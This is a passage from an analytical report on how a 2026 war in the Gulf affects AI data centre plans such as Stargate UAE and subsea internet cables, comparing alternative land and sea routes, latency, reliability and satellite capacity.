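Some of the demand is domestic. Larry Ellison of Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, has said the project will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. That work could continue over networks inside the country.

### What the owners have changed

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, a project led by the Emirati company G42. It is planned to have a capacity of 1 gigawatt (GW) and cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Steptoe and Scroll.in both give its capacity as 5 GW, which is the planned capacity of the whole campus.

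| Project | Planned size | Change since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | None announced; unnamed people describe a split across several sites |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW of the 5 GW | First 200 MW built; extra protection reported |
| Hexagon, a Saudi government data centre | 480 MW | None known |
| Microsoft in the Emirates | $15 billion by 2029 | None known |
| Amazon's AI hub in Riyadh | $5 billion | None known |
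| Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips | None known |

The largest reported change is to the campus. Six people told Reuters in September that the Emirates was revising the plan, according to The Straits Times. Four of them said the single 26-square-km site in Abu Dhabi would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The redesign also included interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles.

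In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war.

G42 replied that work was going as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. This doesn't quite contradict the unnamed sources, who expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection. If they are right, up to 80 per cent of the planned capacity could move:

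(5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 80 per cent

Reuters could not establish whether the changes would delay the campus or raise its cost. The first phase seems roughly on time. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that its first two buildings, with a combined 200 MW, were complete by 8 December. That met the 2026 construction target, although finished buildings may still lack chips or customers.

Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy but would require more fibre. If developers trained one model across several sites, the links between those sites would have to carry much of the traffic that now stays inside one building. Those links could run over land within the Emirates. Some of the mountains under consideration are in Fujairah, where data centres would be close to the cables' landing stations and one attack could more easily reach both.

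### Predictions about investors

Most warnings about investors are forecasts. Steptoe expects a long suspension of construction to weaken confidence in the Gulf's AI plans, and Scroll.in argues that the war has destroyed the stability the investments depended on. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. None of them names a major technology company that has left, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia do not seem to have publicly withdrawn the commitments in the table.

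Companies also have commercial reasons to stay. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an AWS partner, told Haranas that computing capacity for AI remained scarce. A company short of capacity may accept a risky site, particularly if a Gulf government helps pay to protect it.

Cloud customers can leave the Gulf more easily than data centre owners can. Christian expects customers to weigh the risk of war when they choose a region and to pay for backups in other countries, which may require governments to relax their rules on keeping data at home. These backups would send more traffic out of the Gulf even in quiet periods, so customers who protect themselves against strikes on data centres would rely more on international links.

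Amazon's plans will be better evidence than the forecasts. In September the company said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in both countries and would give an update "in the coming months". It does not seem to have announced a reopening date for either region.

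## Routes that avoid the Gulf and the Red Sea

Before the war, cable owners who wanted to avoid the Red Sea often chose the Gulf instead, as those of Sea-Me-We 6 did. "Everyone has been trying to find alternate routes," the subsea cable consultant Hasnain Ali said in a March Bloomberg report carried by Gulf Times. The war closed the Gulf option as well, so owners must now choose between a very long sea route around Africa and a route over land. Several of the land routes begin with a subsea cable inside the Gulf, so they avoid the Strait of Hormuz but not the waters where work on Pearls stopped.

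### Project Waterworth

Meta's own alternative is Project Waterworth, a subsea cable of more than 50,000 km. Meta (2025) announced it in February 2025, a year before the war, with landings in the United States, Brazil, South Africa and India. The project is supposed to reach five continents, so it must have at least one landing outside the four that those countries are on. Meta's map shows the cable landing on South Africa's southern coast, according to TechCentral.

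Meta's stated aims for Project Waterworth are economic cooperation, digital inclusion and technological development, particularly in India. According to ITPro's *Meta is building the world's longest subsea cable*, Meta also wants reliable data services for AI, and the project will open three new ocean corridors. Kowatek's *Meta confirms 'Project Waterworth,' a global subsea cable project spanning 50,000 kilometers* (2025), a repost of a news report, adds that Meta wants more control over how it runs its own services.

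The same report puts the cost at over $10 billion, while ITPro describes only a "multi-billion dollar" investment. The higher figure is at least plausible, because it works out at a similar cost per kilometre to Fibre in Gulf:

Waterworth: $10 billion ÷ 50,000 km = $200,000 per km

Fibre in Gulf: $500 million ÷ 2,000 km = $250,000 per km

In March 2026, Gulf Times described Waterworth as "years away from completion". Meta has held talks with Airtel, Jio, Tata Communications and Lightstorm about landing the cable in India, according to TelecomTalk's *Meta in Talks with Indian Telcos for Project Waterworth's Cable Landing*.

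Waterworth would do little for the Gulf states even when finished. None of its announced landings is in the Gulf, so traffic from Doha would first have to reach India. From there it could go to South Africa and then to Europe on another cable, but that route is very long. Waterworth would be more useful for traffic between India and the Americas, which could avoid the Middle East.

Meta has kept investing in cables elsewhere. In September 2026 it announced Petal, which will connect France and the United States. *Meta is building one of the world's biggest undersea cable networks* (LaForge, 2026) describes Petal as the latest of more than 20 subsea projects the company has backed.

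### Across Oman and Saudi Arabia

Of the land routes, the one across the Arabian peninsula is the easiest for operators to use now. A cable from India can land in Oman or at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz. Its traffic can then cross Saudi Arabia to the Red Sea coast near Jeddah, well north of Yemen, and continue by sea to Egypt. That path avoids both Hormuz and Bab el-Mandeb. It crosses one land border if it runs directly from Oman to Saudi Arabia, or two if it goes through the Emirates.

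Mauldin told Bloomberg that operators could reroute traffic across Oman and Saudi Arabia, although internet speeds in the region might fall. Several national operators own parts of the path, so a customer may need more than one contract.

This route still depends on Egypt and the northern Red Sea. According to Tanner's *Telecom Egypt to extend Red2Med system to Taba with petabit link*, Telecom Egypt is adding capacity there and has hired the Greek company Power Sub Link to build a subsea cable from Sharm El Sheikh up the Gulf of Aqaba to Taba. Taba is close to the Jordanian port of Aqaba, so a land route through Jordan could in principle join the Egyptian network there, but the extension itself does not bypass the blockage off Yemen.

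### Through Jordan to Israel or Syria

A route north through Jordan can reach the Mediterranean without passing through Egypt or the Red Sea. Google's Blue-Raman is also meant to avoid Egypt, but it has a section in the Red Sea.

Israel's largest telecoms group, Bezeq, has disclosed ties with Saudi telecoms companies and a surge in traffic on its land links, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel's Bezeq reveals Saudi telecom ties amid Iran war* (2026). Bezeq also wants more subsea cables in the Mediterranean. Israel and Saudi Arabia share no land border, so a land link between them has to cross Jordan. The surge is some of the best evidence that operators are using land routes during the war and not just announcing them, although Bezeq has an interest in reporting a surge.

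The Saudi group stc is backing a route through Syria. Its SilkLink project would, according to Steptoe, revive the Syrian part of JADI, a land route that ran from Jeddah through Amman and Damascus to Istanbul until the Syrian civil war cut it. The project costs $800 million and includes data centres, landing stations for subsea cables and more than 4,500 km of fibre. Zawya reports that stc holds 75 per cent and the Syrian Sovereign Fund 25 per cent. Neither partner seems to have published a capacity figure.

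Saudi Arabia and Syria announced SilkLink on 7 February 2026, three weeks before the first air strikes, so the war did not prompt it. Little progress has been visible since. In November the Syrian communications minister was still explaining the project's benefits to the head of the ITU, and the two agreed to keep coordinating (Al Fawaz, 2026, *La Syrie et l'UIT examinent le projet Silk Link*). Neither stc nor its subsidiary center3 seems to have announced another major land route since March.

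Traffic from SilkLink could continue to Turkey or leave Syria by sea. A new cable, Ugarit 2, would run 240 km from Tartous to Cyprus with 24 fibre pairs. Its owners were surveying the route and hoped to open it in early 2028, according to Telecompaper's *Unifi, Syrian Telecom and Cyta sign Ugarit 2 submarine cable deal*. In September Syria announced an agreement for another cable to Cyprus, Ebla, according to Jeles's *Syria, Cyprus sign agreement to establish Ebla submarine cable* (2026).

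Cables that land on the Syrian coast can also be damaged. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reports that damage to the cable between Tartous and Alexandria severely disrupted internet service across Syria. The state operator blamed sabotage, but the report gives no evidence of it.

### Through Iraq to Turkey

Most of the recent agreements concern Iraq. GBI had already opened a route in 2013 from the landing station at Al-Faw through Iraq to Istanbul and Frankfurt, which it called the first land network to connect all the Gulf countries to Europe, according to Lightwave's *Gulf Bridge International opens terrestrial fiber network from the Persian Gulf* (2013). Subsea cables nonetheless remained the main choice. Before the 2026 war, the Iraqi company iQ Networks had just over 1 Tbit/s on its transit network, according to Developing Telecoms' *iQ Networks, GBI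 sign dark fibre deal*. That is less than a tenth of the design capacity of one 2Africa fibre pair.

In October 2025, GBI chose Nokia to equip a new, larger route through Iraq with up to 50 Tbit/s of capacity, Converge Digest reported. Telecompaper's *Iraq commissions GBI's North Express Route* reports that Iraq's communications minister, Mustafa Jabbar Sanad, commissioned that route in November 2026. It is probably the network that Nokia equipped, and it is the clearest case of a new land route opening during the war.

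Others signed agreements that autumn:

- **September.** Ooredoo and Iraq's state telecoms company agreed to carry traffic from the Gulf to Europe across Iraq, according to Lee (2026), in *Transit Cable Deal Links Gulf to Europe via Iraq*.
- **October.** Ooredoo's subsidiary OFN agreed to buy several pairs of dark fibre from iQ Networks, according to Tanner, in *OFN and iQ to create terrestrial fibre link across Iraq*. Dark fibre is unused glass that the buyer connects to its own equipment. The pairs would join the Fibre in Gulf cable at its Iraqi landing.
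- **November.** Iraq signed transit agreements with the Emirati group Etisalat, now called e&, and with Alliance Networks of Bahrain, according to Lee (2026), in *New Transit Deals to Route East-West Telecoms Cable through Iraq*.

The October agreement still needs regulatory and government approval, according to *New Fibre Route to Link Gulf and Europe via Iraq* (Lee, 2026). It also depends on the Fibre in Gulf cable, which ASN has not finished.

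The largest plan is WorldLink, a $700 million system that the Iraqi and Emirati investors Tech 964 and Breeze Investments are developing with DIL Technologies. It would run by sea from Abu Dhabi to the Faw peninsula and then along two land corridors to Turkey. Its target capacity is 900 Tbit/s, according to w.media's *Iraqi-UAE World Link project expands Eurasia connectivity ambitions* (2026). Like SilkLink, it dates from February 2026, before the war. Its backers expected construction to take four to five years, according to TRT World, so it is unlikely to be complete before 2030.

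Abu Dhabi and Faw are both inside the Gulf, so WorldLink's sea section between them would not need to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, although Steptoe describes it as doing so. Laying the cable would still require an installation ship in the Gulf.

There will be fewer separate routes than agreements. Both GBI and OFN buy fibre from iQ Networks, so their traffic may share the same trenches. Horizon appears to be involved in both Zain Omantel International's corridor to Frankfurt, which MSP Channel describes, and Babylon GW, which Capacity describes in a rather promotional article. Iraq's coastline is also very short, so cables from the Gulf have to land close together and near the Iranian border. Traffic can avoid that coast by entering Iraq over land from Kuwait or Saudi Arabia.

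| Route | Owner or operator | Capacity | Stage in early December 2026 | Main land borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman or Fujairah to Jeddah | Several national operators | Not public | In use | Oman–Saudi Arabia, or two borders through the Emirates |
| Saudi Arabia to Israel | Bezeq at the Israeli end | Not public | Bezeq reports a surge on its land links | Saudi Arabia–Jordan, Jordan–Israel |
| SilkLink | stc and the Syrian Sovereign Fund | Not public | Agreement signed | Saudi Arabia–Jordan, Jordan–Syria, possibly Syria–Turkey |
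| North Express Route | GBI | Probably up to 50 Tbit/s | Commissioned in November | Iraq–Turkey, Turkey–EU |
| Fibre in Gulf and OFN's Iraqi fibre | Ooredoo | 720 Tbit/s at sea; land section not public | Contracts signed, approvals pending | Iraq–Turkey, Turkey–EU |
| WorldLink | Tech 964, Breeze Investments and DIL Technologies | 900 Tbit/s planned | Planned, with four to five years of construction | Iraq–Turkey, Turkey–EU |

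### How much delay a detour adds

The table compares three paths from Doha to Frankfurt, at 200 km of fibre per millisecond (ms). The distances are rough estimates based on maps and shipping routes, and real cables would be somewhat longer. The time is for a signal and its reply:

| Path from Doha to Frankfurt | Approximate length | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sea to Al-Faw, then through Iraq and Turkey | 6,000 km | 2 × 6,000 ÷ 200 | 60 ms |
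| Red Sea and Egypt | 10,000 km | 2 × 10,000 ÷ 200 | 100 ms |
| Around Africa | 21,000 km | 2 × 21,000 ÷ 200 | 210 ms |

The route around Africa takes 150 ms longer than the one through Iraq. It also has to leave the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, unless the traffic goes overland to Fujairah or Oman.

The land route saves an estimated 40 ms compared with the Red Sea. GBI claims the same saving for its route through Iraq, according to Intelligent CIO Middle East's *GBI diversifies North Route through Iraq, enhancing Smart Network*. The distances are approximate, so the exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that the company's figure is reasonable.

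An extra 150 ms hardly affects a backup or a large download. It is more noticeable on a website, because a browser typically needs about three exchanges with a distant server before a new page starts to appear:

3 × 150 = 450 ms, or almost half a second

A phone call routed around Africa would have a one-way delay of about 105 ms, before any delay from equipment. The ITU's usual guideline for a comfortable conversation is a maximum of 150 ms, so the call should still work, but equipment could add only about 45 ms before it exceeded the guideline.

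Databases can suffer most. A bank may keep matching records in Doha and Frankfurt and wait for Frankfurt to confirm each change before it makes the next. The land route would allow about 16 such changes a second, and the route around Africa fewer than five:

1,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7

1,000 ÷ 210 ≈ 4.8

Banks can reduce the problem by processing unrelated changes in parallel or by not waiting for confirmation. With the second method, some recent records could be lost if the building in Doha were destroyed.

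### Are land routes safer?

The main advantage of a land route in this war is that repairs don't require a cable ship. A crew can drive to a break, dig up the fibre and rejoin it, often within a day. But fibre breaks more often on land than at sea, because builders dig through it and thieves sometimes cut it, mistaking it for copper.

An invented example shows how these two things balance. Suppose a land route breaks ten times a year for half a day each time. A subsea cable breaks once in five years, and the repair takes three weeks in peacetime or six months in a war:

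Land: 10 × 0.5 = 5 days a year

Subsea, peacetime: 21 ÷ 5 ≈ 4 days a year

Subsea, war: 180 ÷ 5 = 36 days a year

On these assumptions, the land and sea routes are about equally reliable in peacetime. The land route is much more reliable when repair ships can't work, unless crews can't reach it either.

The common objection that land routes have lower capacity applies mainly to existing networks. Steptoe gives a maximum of about 144 fibre pairs for a land cable, compared with 16 to 24 for a typical modern subsea cable. Subsea cables are limited to fewer pairs because their repeaters must be powered from shore, whereas amplifiers on land can draw power locally. The Gulf's older land networks have low capacity because their owners installed little equipment, and the owners could add more if customers paid for it.

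Those amplifiers are also vulnerable to attack. They usually sit in small buildings every 80 to 100 km, so a cable across Iraq would need about ten. A missile is unlikely to hit a buried fibre by chance, but an attacker could aim at an amplifier building, the power supply or a bridge that carries the fibre. Iran has already hit data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain, and it could reach equipment in Iraq or Saudi Arabia just as easily.

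Every country on the route can also delay permits, raise fees or block traffic. WorldLink must cross both federal Iraq and the autonomous Kurdish region before it reaches Turkey. Steptoe lists higher construction costs and differing national regulations among the drawbacks. It also describes Iraq and Syria as still unstable to varying degrees. Turkey is more stable, but every Iraqi route in the table passes through it, so one dispute with Ankara could affect them all.

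Land routes are therefore a good addition to the Gulf's subsea cables but a poor replacement for them. They are most useful when operators spread their capacity across different countries as well as different companies. A Gulf operator with capacity through both Iraq and Saudi Arabia would be much safer than one with two contracts on the same Iraqi fibre.

### What African countries would gain

Waterworth is the only large project here with a confirmed plan to land in sub-Saharan Africa. It would give South Africa new connections to India and Brazil. Other African countries could reach it through existing coastal cables, but it would not shorten the route from Kenya to Europe.

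Waterworth's ownership could limit its benefit to African operators. Lehdonvirta and Mikelsaar (2025) point out in *What does Meta's undersea cable plan mean for geopolitics?* that, until recently, large groups of national telecoms companies laid most intercontinental cables. African operators such as Bayobab and WIOCC own part of 2Africa and can sell its capacity themselves. Meta has presented Waterworth as its own project, so these operators may have to buy capacity on it from Meta, if Meta offers any.

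The routes through Iraq would mainly help the Gulf states and traffic between Europe and Asia. To use them, an East African provider would first have to get its data into the Gulf, and Pearls was supposed to be one way to do that.

The route across Saudi Arabia looks more useful for East Africa. An older cable, TEAMS, already connects Mombasa to Fujairah, so Kenyan traffic could go from there to Jeddah over land and on to Marseille through Egypt. The total distance would be roughly 11,500 km, compared with 15,600 km around the Cape:

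2 × (15,600 − 11,500) ÷ 200 ≈ 41 ms saved

That would be an improvement, but the provider would have to pay for two subsea sections and a land crossing, and the Gulf states would compete for the same land capacity during a crisis. West African countries would gain little from these land routes because their traffic already reaches Europe along the west coast.

### Satellites

Satellites avoid both seas and every border dispute on the ground, but their capacity is far too small to replace the cables. Steptoe compares one 2Africa fibre pair, at 21 Tbit/s, with about a million connections to satellites in low Earth orbit. That implies 21 Mbit/s for each connection, enough for a household:

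21 Tbit/s ÷ 1,000,000 = 21 Mbit/s

Newer cables widen the gap. Meta's Petal is designed to carry a petabit (1,000 Tbit/s), according to Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell (2026), in *Inside Petal*. At the same rate, that would equal about 48 million satellite connections:

1,000 Tbit/s ÷ 21 Mbit/s ≈ 48 million

Steptoe also writes that cables have much lower delay than satellites. That is true of older satellites about 36,000 km up, where a signal takes around 240 ms to travel up and back down. The same trip takes about 4 ms for a satellite 550 km up, so delay is not the main problem with the newer systems. They could keep a hospital, a bank's head office or a government ministry connected during a cable outage, unless too many other people nearby were trying to use the same satellites.
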